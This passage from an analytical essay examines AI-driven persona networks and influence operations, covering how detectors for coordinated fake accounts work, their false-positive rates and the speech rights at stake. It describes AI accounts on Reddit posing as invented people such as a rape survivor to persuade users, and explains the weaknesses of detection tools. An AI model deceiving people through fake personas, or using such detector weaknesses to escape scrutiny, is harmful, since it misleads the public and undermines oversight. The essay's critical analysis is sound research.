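6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence.

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates few of the operations it tracks above 1 or 2. OpenAI rated the Russian operation it calls "Dark Clark" a 5, the first 5 it has given.

Dark Clark's operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a sham think tank through an invented director, "Mia Clark", and its local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The high rating came from a different trick, described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera,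 a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest refusing entry to people who profess support for Bandera. Johnson adds that during protests in Bolivia in May, the group also released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, which the government had to deny.

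In the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", seven invented journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, and OpenAI rated this work a 4. The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, the part of the operation most like a fake crowd. The comments drew little engagement, and OpenAI rated them a 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, OpenAI also finds that those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts.

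The most successful operators got their results by fooling particular people, such as an editor or a head teacher, who then passed the material on in good faith. A system that searches for coordinated accounts would probably have missed these operators, which matters for the case for suppressing persona networks. The ratings also need careful interpretation. OpenAI warned that the Russian operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and the scale tracks who repeats a story, which is weak evidence of who believes it. A far-right Polish politician, for example, may well have already disliked Bandera's admirers before the Russian operators sent any email to Lima.

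Operators can also fake the evidence of reach. Before the American midterms of November 2026, *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation into Russian AI videos that smeared Democrats. The videos showed signs of inflated view counts. An inflated count is a crude form of synthetic consensus because it can mislead both viewers and researchers into thinking that many people are watching.

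### What AI might change

Most of these results come from operations that people ran, or that used AI mainly to save effort. Experiments give some idea of what better AI could do. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for political candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points. But participants in such studies have agreed to a long conversation, and few people would agree to one with a stranger in a comment thread.

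Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more realistic test. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as invented people, such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. These personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The researchers had not asked the forum's users for consent, and after protests they decided not to publish the study.

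The test shows that people on a busy forum could find fake personas persuasive. But users of r/changemyview come to have their minds changed, and they give up nothing by awarding a delta. The gap between 17% and 18% also gives little support to the fear that personal data makes AI much more persuasive. The test is limited even more as evidence about synthetic consensus, because each comment had to persuade by its argument, whereas a persona network is supposed to persuade by how many personas appear to agree.

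Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) secretly gave a single upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news site, and those comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher than comments they left alone. When they gave a false downvote instead, other users corrected it. Faked approval can therefore attract real approval, at least in ratings. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which small groups had to agree on a name for a pictured face. The researchers planted members who insisted on another name, and groups tended to switch once the planted members made up about a quarter of the group. No known network of fake personas comes near a quarter of a large platform's users, but twenty personas added to a local forum with sixty active members would reach that share. People give up a made-up name much more easily than a political belief,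 so a quarter is at best a rough guide.

Schroeder and colleagues think synthetic consensus may sway real users, who then spread the story themselves, but they call such pathways conditional. They expect the most harm where platforms reward coordinated messages and put engagement before authenticity, and less if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. Platforms also have a commercial reason to step in before fake users drive real ones away, but Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

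### Acting before harm is proved

Supporters of early action can fairly say that waiting for proof means waiting until the damage is done. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) take this argument seriously in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, but they found little empirical support for the belief that cognitive warfare changes behaviour much. NATO uses the term for campaigns that target whole populations to change their attitudes and behaviour.

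They use Slovakia to show how hard it is to isolate the cause of an election result. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which the pro-EU candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He lost, and many reports treated the recording as decisive. But Russia had been trying to influence Slovak opinion for years, and only 18% of Slovaks said they trusted their government, so nobody can say how much the recording affected the result.

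David Kaye, a former UN expert on free expression, holds that a state restricting speech must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat. The Leiden lawyers suggest that states might be able to act without such proof under the precautionary principle, which the EU uses when scientists have identified potentially dangerous effects but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Even then, they would let states use AI tools against a campaign only after an authority had declared a public crisis, meaning extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health. Without such a crisis, they think the platforms' own legal duties are enough. They report an objection from the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who would not apply the principle to harmful speech at all. He fears it would give regulators broad, if temporary, powers over speech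 that belong with parliaments.

Husovec has the stronger argument, for a reason that goes beyond who holds the power. If a regulator bans a harmless pesticide, farmers lose money, but the public can still discover the mistake and argue for lifting the ban. Suppressing genuine speech may silence the people who would have pointed out the mistake. Precaution is therefore a reason to avoid rash defences as well as a reason not to leave networks alone. The precautionary argument also shares the weakness of *Dennis*, since anyone who imagines a grave enough harm can use it to justify acting on a very small chance of that harm.

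The crisis condition limits the principle, but it fits persona networks badly, because an operator who spends a year building trusted personas has done most of the work before anyone would declare a crisis. A better limit comes from the European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution, under which regulators should review their measures as new evidence comes in and may make someone responsible for producing it. Here, that would mean giving outside researchers the data on every network a platform removes, as Twitter did in 2022. Without that data, a state could keep acting as a precaution for decades and never learn whether it had needed to.

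Critics of early action reply, in DiResta's words, that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*." She takes such operations seriously enough to have spent years exposing them. Her rule should be the default, but it does not prove that the networks are harmless. Researchers study the networks that were caught, and those that escaped detection may also have been better at persuading people. The 2022 figures also come from the months before ChatGPT existed. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they are not evidence of danger, because a state could say the same about any threat it had failed to find.

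### One network or many

The table applies each threshold to the evidence. For the two middle tests, it uses a serious distortion of public debate as the harm, instead of the end of democracy.

| Threshold | One operation | Many operations together |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aims (KPD, 1956) | Met only if the operator wants to abolish democracy | Not met, since the operators share no aim |
| Specific signs that success is possible (NPD, 2017) | Not met by most; Dark Clark comes closest | Arguable in small communities |
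| Danger established and imminent (Refah, 2003) | Not met | Not met |
| Gravity discounted by improbability (*Dennis*, 1951) | Met by almost anything, if the feared harm is grave enough | The same |
| Incitement to imminent lawless action (*Brandenburg*, 1969) | Not met unless the posts incite a crime | Not met, since one speaker does not answer for others |

The possibility of swinging a close election does not by itself meet the NPD test. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A network of fake personas that reached 600,000 of Al Gore's supporters there and brought one extra voter in every thousand to the polls would have reversed the result, and no survey would have detected the effect. But a newspaper column or rain that afternoon could also have reversed it. The German judges asked for specific signs for this reason. They rejected the argument that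 a party's statements might lead people to act, because that is true of everything a party says.

Dark Clark comes closest to being dangerous enough because the Bolivian recording was a specific lie, told in a tense city, that a government felt it had to answer. The recording would justify a quick public correction and a search for whoever made it, but it is weak grounds for monitoring everyone who posts about Bolivian politics.

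The combined size of many operations is limited evidence of danger. If nobody liked half a million tweets from one network, half a million more from another do not make them persuasive. The total does matter for trust, since readers who know that many accounts are fake may start to doubt the real ones, and in small forums, where several modest networks could outnumber the real users. It can support general rules, such as a duty on platforms to look for networks and report what they find. But because the total cannot show that any particular network is dangerous, it cannot justify a severe penalty for one operator, whose own reach may have been close to nothing.

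Harassment may be the exception. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could direct tailored abuse at a journalist or a politician, who might leave public life before anyone discovered that the critics were fake. A court could ask whether the campaign was objectively likely to drive people out of politics, without having to determine whether the posts had changed anyone's opinion. That likelihood is what the German judges meant by an atmosphere of fear, and they were willing to find one in a single region.

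## How does AI detect coordinated personas, and how often does it accuse real people?

Investigators who suspect a persona network may want to establish that software wrote the posts, that the accounts work together, and that a particular operator, perhaps a foreign state, directs them. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and some of the worst public mistakes came from people who had evidence for one claim but announced another.

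### Scoring single accounts

The oldest automated method classifies accounts one at a time. Researchers collect accounts that people have labelled as human or automated, and train a program to find the features that separate the two groups. The program then gives each new account a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. For years, researchers studying bots on Twitter most often used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University. According to *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), its latest version evaluates more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, friends, network, timing, language and sentiment.

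Newer tools are designed to detect accounts that use AI. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes one that combines profile details and text with the order of an account's posts, reposts and replies. It measures how far a compression program can shrink that sequence. Repetitive sequences shrink more, and repetition suggests automation.

Other detectors examine only the text and estimate whether a language model wrote it. Even a correct estimate reveals little about whether the account is fake, because many real people ask a chatbot to draft or translate their posts, and the Internet Research Agency's staff wrote theirs without one.

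### Finding clusters

Since a good fake persona looks normal by itself, investigators also compare accounts with one another. They assume that genuine users behave at least somewhat distinctively, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains. A typical search has five steps:

1. Choose a trace that accounts leave, such as links, hashtags, wording or posting times.
2. Connect each account to the items it shared, giving less weight to items that are popular across the whole platform.
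3. Connect two accounts to each other if they have more in common than their level of activity would lead one to expect.
4. Delete the weak connections and look for tight groups among the rest.
5. Have a person read what each group posted.

The third step needs to correct for posting volume. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) scores pairs of Telegram channels by dividing the number of matching post pairs by √(*n*₁ × *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Two channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches score 0.2, while two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches score only 0.05. Without the correction, large news channels ranked above the fake campaigns the researchers had planted, because news channels all report the same events.

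*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes one search for accounts that promoted the same website. The search found a group posting identical content in favour of one candidate within five minutes of each other. None of the posts had hashtags, which is unusual on TikTok.

Investigators often describe such a cluster as too similar to have arisen by chance. That is good evidence that the accounts did not act independently, but real people often coordinate too. Union members who post the same script on the same morning would also look too similar for chance. Coordination doesn't imply automation either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) cites research that found little or no correlation between the two, and gives online fandoms as a harmless example of people coordinating by hand.

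### Language models and private records

A language model can check whether a profile is consistent with several months of the account's posts. It can also detect when accounts make the same argument in different words. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that combine a language model's analysis of the text with a map of connections between accounts, so that accounts stand out if they both post at the same times and write alike.

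The model's classification depends on what it has learned to treat as ordinary, and it can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) says such detectors may work less well for some communities, though it does not measure this, and recommends using them only for a first screening before a person decides. But human reviewers are also biased. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people tend to think accounts they disagree with are bots.

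The best evidence that the same people control several accounts is usually private. A platform can see which device an account uses, where and when it logs in, and which email address or phone number its owner registered. The personas in the Russian bot farm of 2024, for example, had email addresses from two domains that the operators controlled. These records can also mislead, since a family may share a tablet, a campaign office may share a connection, and a mobile network may route thousands of customers through one internet address. An AI company can see when one customer asks for posts in the voices of twenty people, which is strong evidence of a common author but not of bad intent. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, for example, had a model write for up to twenty invented channels at a time to test their detectors, and never posted any of it.

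| Evidence | Did software write the text? | Does one operator control the accounts? | Does a foreign state direct them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a single account | Sometimes suggests it | No | No |
| Cluster of similar accounts | No | Shows they are not independent, but not why | No |
| Language model's judgement | Suggests it | Suggests it | No |
| Devices, logins and registration details | No | Often strong evidence | May show a location, but not an employer |
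| Prompts to an AI model | Yes, for text written with that model | Strong evidence of a common author | Only if the operator reveals it |

The last column is nearly empty because showing that a government directs an account requires evidence of who gives the orders and who pays. A login from Moscow may place someone in Moscow, but millions of people there have opinions that the government doesn't pay them to express. The US Justice Department could link the bot farm to RT and the FSB because investigators had learned who organised it and who approved the money, which nobody could have worked out from the posts.

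### Why most flagged accounts can be real

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and 0.5% of them are fake (the base rate). A detector catches 90% of the fakes and correctly clears 99% of the real accounts. It therefore flags 45,000 of the 50,000 fake accounts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950,000 real accounts, which is 99,500 people. These are false positives. The detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is only 31% (45,000 of 144,500).

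In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of real accounts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| Base rate | Real accounts cleared | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 45,000 | 99,500 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% | 45,000 | 9,950 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4% |

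The first and last rows use the same detector, but the population in the last row has a tenth as many fakes. A vendor who advertises 99% accuracy therefore can't tell a buyer how many of the flags will be right without knowing how common fakes are on the buyer's platform. Even in the best of the three cases, the detector wrongly flags nearly 10,000 real people.

A second check can help a great deal. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the flagged accounts in the first row, it would keep 40,500 fakes and 995 real people, for a precision of 98%. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which can be true of text detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two of them on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly wrong. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422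 expected if their errors were unrelated. The assumption is much less safe for detecting coordination, because if a hundred activists agree to post the same message at noon, a detector that compares wording and one that compares timing will both flag them.

### What happened when researchers checked the flags

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify. Nearly half were American and German politicians or bots, and most of those bots were openly labelled. The rest came from a collection that Botometer's own developers had labelled and used to train it. Given one bot and one human at random, Botometer gave the bot the higher score 85% of the time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then calculated that, in a population with 15% bots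 and with a strict threshold from an earlier German study, 41% of the flagged accounts would be human and Botometer would miss about 80% of the bots. If the humans were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts would be human. Scores also changed over time. Over three months, 7.4% of the German politicians crossed the threshold at least once, compared with 0.6% of the Americans.

Politicians are unusual users, however. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined accounts that Botometer flagged under realistic research conditions. They repeated the German study, which had reported that 9.9% of the parties' Twitter followers were social bots. With the same threshold 20 months later, Botometer flagged 51.8%. They inspected 109 of these accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only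 once, including one whose owner had asked Microsoft for help with her account. In a study of vaccine tweets, they checked 121 of almost 198,000 supposed bots. Of these, 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation, many of them doctors and scientists. The other five used some harmless automation.

They also found that the usual method is circular. Researchers need to know roughly how many bots there are to choose a sensible threshold, but they were using the threshold to estimate that number. Someone who expects many bots will choose a low threshold and find many.

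Hays and colleagues explained why detectors with near-perfect test scores do badly in practice. On one popular dataset, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One such question worked because researchers had collected the dataset's genuine accounts from people who had tweeted the word "earthquake", so a program trained on that data may learn to recognise people who discuss earthquakes. Programs trained on one dataset generally did poorly on the others.

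Bot researchers object to some of this criticism. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), Cresci, Yang and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop Botometer, point out that many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, so it is unfair to count it as an error when they flag a harmless one. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil condemned a whole field on the evidence of one tool and ignored methods that compare groups of accounts. That objection is right, but the point about partial automation justifies very few of the flags on vaccine tweets, since only five of the 121 accounts showed any automation.

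Researchers still use Botometer, and some still find that it gives high scores to accounts that seem to belong to real people. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who share false news, researchers reviewed all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4, suspected only 11 of being bots, and kept everyone in the sample.

Two detectors can also flag the same share of accounts while disagreeing about which ones. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) compared Botometer with Bot Sentinel, which looks for a broader class of bad accounts. Both flagged about a quarter of the accounts, which the paper treated as reassuring. They agreed on 62% of individual accounts, but two tools that each flagged a quarter at random would agree about as often. Matching totals might be good enough for a news report, but they don't justify suspending any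 particular account.

### Tests on AI-written accounts

Most of the accounts in these tests were older than ChatGPT. If software can now write like a person, defenders might do better to ignore the text and look at an account's age, followers and profile. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested this on 2,432 Twitter accounts. A program that used only such features rated a random bot as more likely to be a bot than a random human 97.7% of the time, compared with 83% for a program that used only text. Making the bots' text look more human barely changed the first program's results.

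The result is encouraging, but the program may partly have learned to tell famous people from everyone else. One of its features was Twitter's old verification badge. Few ordinary people had the badge, but 46% of the human accounts in this dataset did. Account age can mislead the program too, because a real person who joins a platform to argue about an election has a new account. Katyal's data also included no accounts run by AI.

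The study by Antonakaki and Ioannidis tests the problem more directly. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels in English and Russian, most of them from channels that followed the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They inserted campaigns by 5 to 20 invented channels into part of this data, so they knew exactly which channels were fake. AI wrote all the text for these campaigns, and all the claims were fictional. Simple detectors, such as one that searched for identical text, each caught only the pattern they were designed for. The best detector compared the meaning of posts, even across the two languages. When set to catch 80% of the fake channels, it flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones if the campaign was conspicuous. For the hardest campaign, it flagged 16.6% of the real channels, and an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious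 would have found at most one fake.

The test conditions also favored the detector, because about one channel in twenty was fake. At the 0.5% base rate in the earlier example, the same error rates would mean that about 2% of flagged channels were fake. Operators adapt to whatever defenders look for, so a detector is likely to perform worse a year after its test.

Real users who write with AI may make the problem worse. In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real channels with ones simulated by a single language model. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, and the detector that compared meaning flagged more than half of them. People on a real platform use many different models and write a good deal themselves, so the 40-fold figure is far too high as a forecast. Still, a detector that relies on fakes being unusually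 alike will be less useful if everyone's posts become more alike.

Detectors that judge only whether AI wrote a text have improved greatly. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts, including 50 Reddit posts, and neither made a mistake. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 200 of them, and even a 1% rate produced the 99,500 false positives above. The false positive rate also depends on the settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" texts and less confident verdicts also counted.

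### Who gets flagged by mistake

Detectors most often wrongly flag people who behave alike for ordinary reasons. Activists copy a message from a campaign email because the organisers asked them to. Fans agree on a time to post so that their hashtag will trend. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends can also align people's behaviour through shared identity or emotion, without any plan. These groups fail a test for independence because they really are coordinated, so measuring coordination more accurately would not clear them.

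Members of a diaspora can look both coordinated and foreign because they may follow the same few news sources from home, react to the same events within the hour, and log in from a country other than the one they write about. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that Malians abroad contributed a substantial share of the posts in one study of Malian Twitter. They also describe the boundary between civic participation and coordinated influence in Mali and Ethiopia as porous.

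Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that, for the hardest campaign, their best detector wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war of June 2025, a detector that compared wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Eight channels are too few for a reliable rate, but the reversal suggests that neither detector simply favours one side. Each flags whichever community is repeating itself in the way that detector measures. In a crisis, that may be the community with the most reason to speak.

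People whom a campaign persuades are also at risk of being flagged. In the simulated version of Telegram, some channels outside the campaign saw its posts and restated its claims in their own words. In one type of campaign, 11 of the roughly 65 outside channels that the detector flagged had done this. If real people behave the same way, a platform that removes every account that looks like part of a persona network will also remove some of the people the network deceived.

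Text detectors have a different bias. Many early ones treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an old OpenAI detector flagged posts from autism forums on Reddit more often than posts from other forums, though the writers were only presumed to be autistic. Both results concern outdated tools, so the 61.3% rate can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

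Current tools may still penalise people who use AI to correct their writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers had AI lightly edit scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. Such a flag can correctly identify AI editing, but it doesn't show that the author is invented. The author may be an immigrant who used AI to correct the grammar in a letter to a councillor.

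### Two public accusations

In April 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury and a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, the British government gave journalists an analysis of Russian propaganda online. The Guardian reported that in this analysis the government had identified two Twitter accounts, @Ian56789 and @Partisangirl, as bots. The first, which had posted about 100 times a day, belonged to a British man who gave a live interview to Sky News within days. The second belonged to Maram Susli, a Syrian-Australian commentator who had already appeared in many videos under her own name.

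Both doubted the official account of Douma, as Russian state media did. That similarity may have made the claim seem plausible, but neither it nor frequent posting is evidence of automation. Gallwitz and Kreil mention an Oxford rule of thumb that treated 50 tweets a day as a sign of a bot, a threshold that many retired people with strong opinions could easily pass. The interview showed that the government had made a specific accusation that a phone call could have disproved, but it did not prove that Ian had no contact with Russia.

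The Hamilton 68 dashboard involved a subtler mistake on a larger scale. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched the public dashboard in August 2017 to show which topics were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the project linked to Russian influence. The project kept the list of accounts secret. Journalists regularly cited the dashboard as showing what Russian bots were promoting.

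Twitter's staff reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data. They concluded in internal emails that the accounts were neither clearly Russian nor clearly automated. Thirty-six of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia, and many of the rest belonged to ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons, often conservatives. Twitter did not make these findings public at the time. The journalist Matt Taibbi published the emails in January 2023.

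The project replied that it had never claimed that all the accounts were bots or under Russian control. That was accurate, since its published method included people who unknowingly repeated Russian themes, and its staff had told journalists not to call all the accounts bots. But a list that mixes Russian state employees with people who happen to agree with them cannot show what Russia is doing, and nobody on it could object because it was secret. In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to call real opponents bots deliberately, because it is an easy way to discredit them.

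### How often platforms reverse themselves

Platforms have more information than outside researchers, so their error rates may be lower, but removal totals don't show how many removals were mistakes. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports one such total, from July. Appeals provide better evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. According to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026), that is around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested with the platforms themselves.

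MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, overturned an even larger share, more than three-quarters of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube that it ruled on between November 2024 and August 2025. Some users won by default, because the centre also ruled for them when a platform did not send it the disputed content, as Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains. Most of the cases it ruled on in that period concerned posts. The centre has since begun to take more disputes about suspended accounts, which its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers.

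Both figures cover every kind of decision, from a deleted photograph to a closed account, and people who feel wronged are more likely to appeal, so neither figure is a false-positive rate for persona detection. If a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 owners appeal and 30 win, then 30% of appeals succeed but only 3% of suspensions are reversed. The true error rate could be higher, since some real people don't appeal, or a little lower, since an operator of fake accounts can also win an appeal. To estimate it, researchers would need platforms to report suspensions for inauthenticity separately and have someone recheck a random sample, including accounts whose owners didn't appeal.

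A low reversal rate would not show that the original decisions were accurate if the appeals repeated the same mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. If the second system relies on the same signals as the first, it will tend to confirm the same false positives. A second coordination detector was less useful than the arithmetic suggested for the same reason.

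*X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that since October 2026, X has required flagged accounts to complete a test designed to show that the user is a real person. Such a test would have helped the British man whose government mistook him for a bot. It would do less for a hundred activists whom a platform suspects of working together, because proving that each of them is human would not remove the suspicion of coordination.

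## Whose speech is burdened, and do people hold back when accounts are monitored?

When a defender removes a synthetic persona, its operator and the people who read its posts may each lose a right. Monitoring also reaches a much larger group of people who keep their accounts but may write less once they know that someone is checking.

### Who can claim a right?

No court has given an AI system free-speech rights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. Any protection for AI-written posts would come from the rights of the people who publish or read them.

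Citizens who write under another name have the strongest claim to protection. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some under her own name and others signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for the unsigned ones. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned the fine 7–2. The majority reasoned that authors may leave out their names just as they may leave out other content, and noted that Ohio had other laws against fraud and libel.

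McIntyre signed in the plural, though she had worked almost alone, with some help from her son and a friend. This slightly exaggerated her support. The court did not treat it as a wrong, but it did not have to decide what Ohio could do about someone who invents fifty parents with names and life stories. Such a person could also cite *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. Six justices agreed that the law went too far, and none of their reasoning allows a government to punish every lie people tell about themselves. An American who runs fifty personas therefore has a serious argument against prosecution, but not against a platform that removes them.

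The European Court of Human Rights gives anonymity less weight. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), it accepted that anonymity protects people from reprisals and helps opinions circulate, but found no absolute right to it. Austrian courts had ordered a newspaper to identify readers who had insulted politicians in its online comments. The European court found a violation because the Austrian courts had not weighed the commenters' anonymity against the politicians' interests. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), it held that Finland had failed to protect a twelve-year-old boy because Finnish law gave the police no way to learn who had posted a sexual advertisement in his name. In Europe, a state may unmask the person behind a persona, and sometimes must be able to, but it has to justify doing so in the particular case.

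### The audience and the foreign speaker

Readers can claim a right to receive speech even if the sender has no right to send it. A 1962 American law made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the post office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. Justice William Douglas reasoned that people would hesitate to request what their own government had condemned, and gave schoolteachers without tenure as an example.

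Lamont knew he was asking for foreign propaganda, but a reader who thinks an RT post comes from a neighbour in Minneapolis has not chosen to hear from RT. The right to receive foreign propaganda is therefore a good reason to let RT publish under its own name, but a much weaker reason to let it pose as the neighbour.

Labels are easier to defend than removal. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about acid rain and nuclear war that the Justice Department had classed as "political propaganda" under a foreign-agents law. He produced a poll suggesting that showing them would lose him votes. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that he had been harmed enough to sue but upheld the classification by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that it kept nobody from seeing the films and gave viewers more information. Nobody disputed that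 the films were Canadian, but a label that wrongly marks a real person as part of a network leaves readers less accurately informed than no label would.

Foreigners' rights depend on where they are and what they do. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), two foreign citizens with temporary permission to live and work in the United States wanted to give money to candidates, and one also wanted to print flyers for Barack Obama and hand them out in Central Park. A panel of three federal judges upheld a law banning both, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. The panel thought that a political community may exclude foreigners from the process of choosing its government. But it read the ban as covering only contributions and spending to elect or defeat a candidate, which left foreigners free to speak about issues. Under that reading, the ban would not cover posts against data centres.

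### What the TikTok case left open

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the U.S. Supreme Court case in which the government came closest to winning a general power against hidden foreign influence. Congress had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or see the app shut down in the United States. The government argued that China could collect data on 170 million American users and that it could secretly alter what they saw. The appeals court had found both reasons compelling.

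The justices upheld the law unanimously, relying only on the first reason, data protection. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and found that Congress would have passed the law to protect data even if it had not been worried about manipulation. Because a rule against collecting data does not depend on what anyone posts, they could apply a less strict test. They also warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. In a footnote they repeated an earlier holding that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A government that wants to suppress a persona network for manipulating opinion can cite that footnote against an operator in Moscow, but the justices did not approve that purpose.

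Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed that purpose. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. Publishers rarely explain how they choose their stories, and in his view Americans keep their rights even if they work with a foreign adversary to decide what to say. His argument is strong for recommendation algorithms, which rank posts much as an editor does, but weaker for persona networks, which make one speaker look like many. A newspaper's readers may not know why it chose a story, but they know that a single newspaper published it.

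Gorsuch also welcomed the court's refusal to use classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen. Account owners face the same problem whenever a state uses secret intelligence to attribute their accounts to a foreign power, because they can't rebut evidence they can't see.

### Who loses something when an account goes?

| Who | What courts have accepted | What they lose if a network is correctly removed |
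|---|---|---|
| AI system | No right of its own | Nothing |
| Foreign state | No First Amendment right when it acts from abroad | Its disguise |
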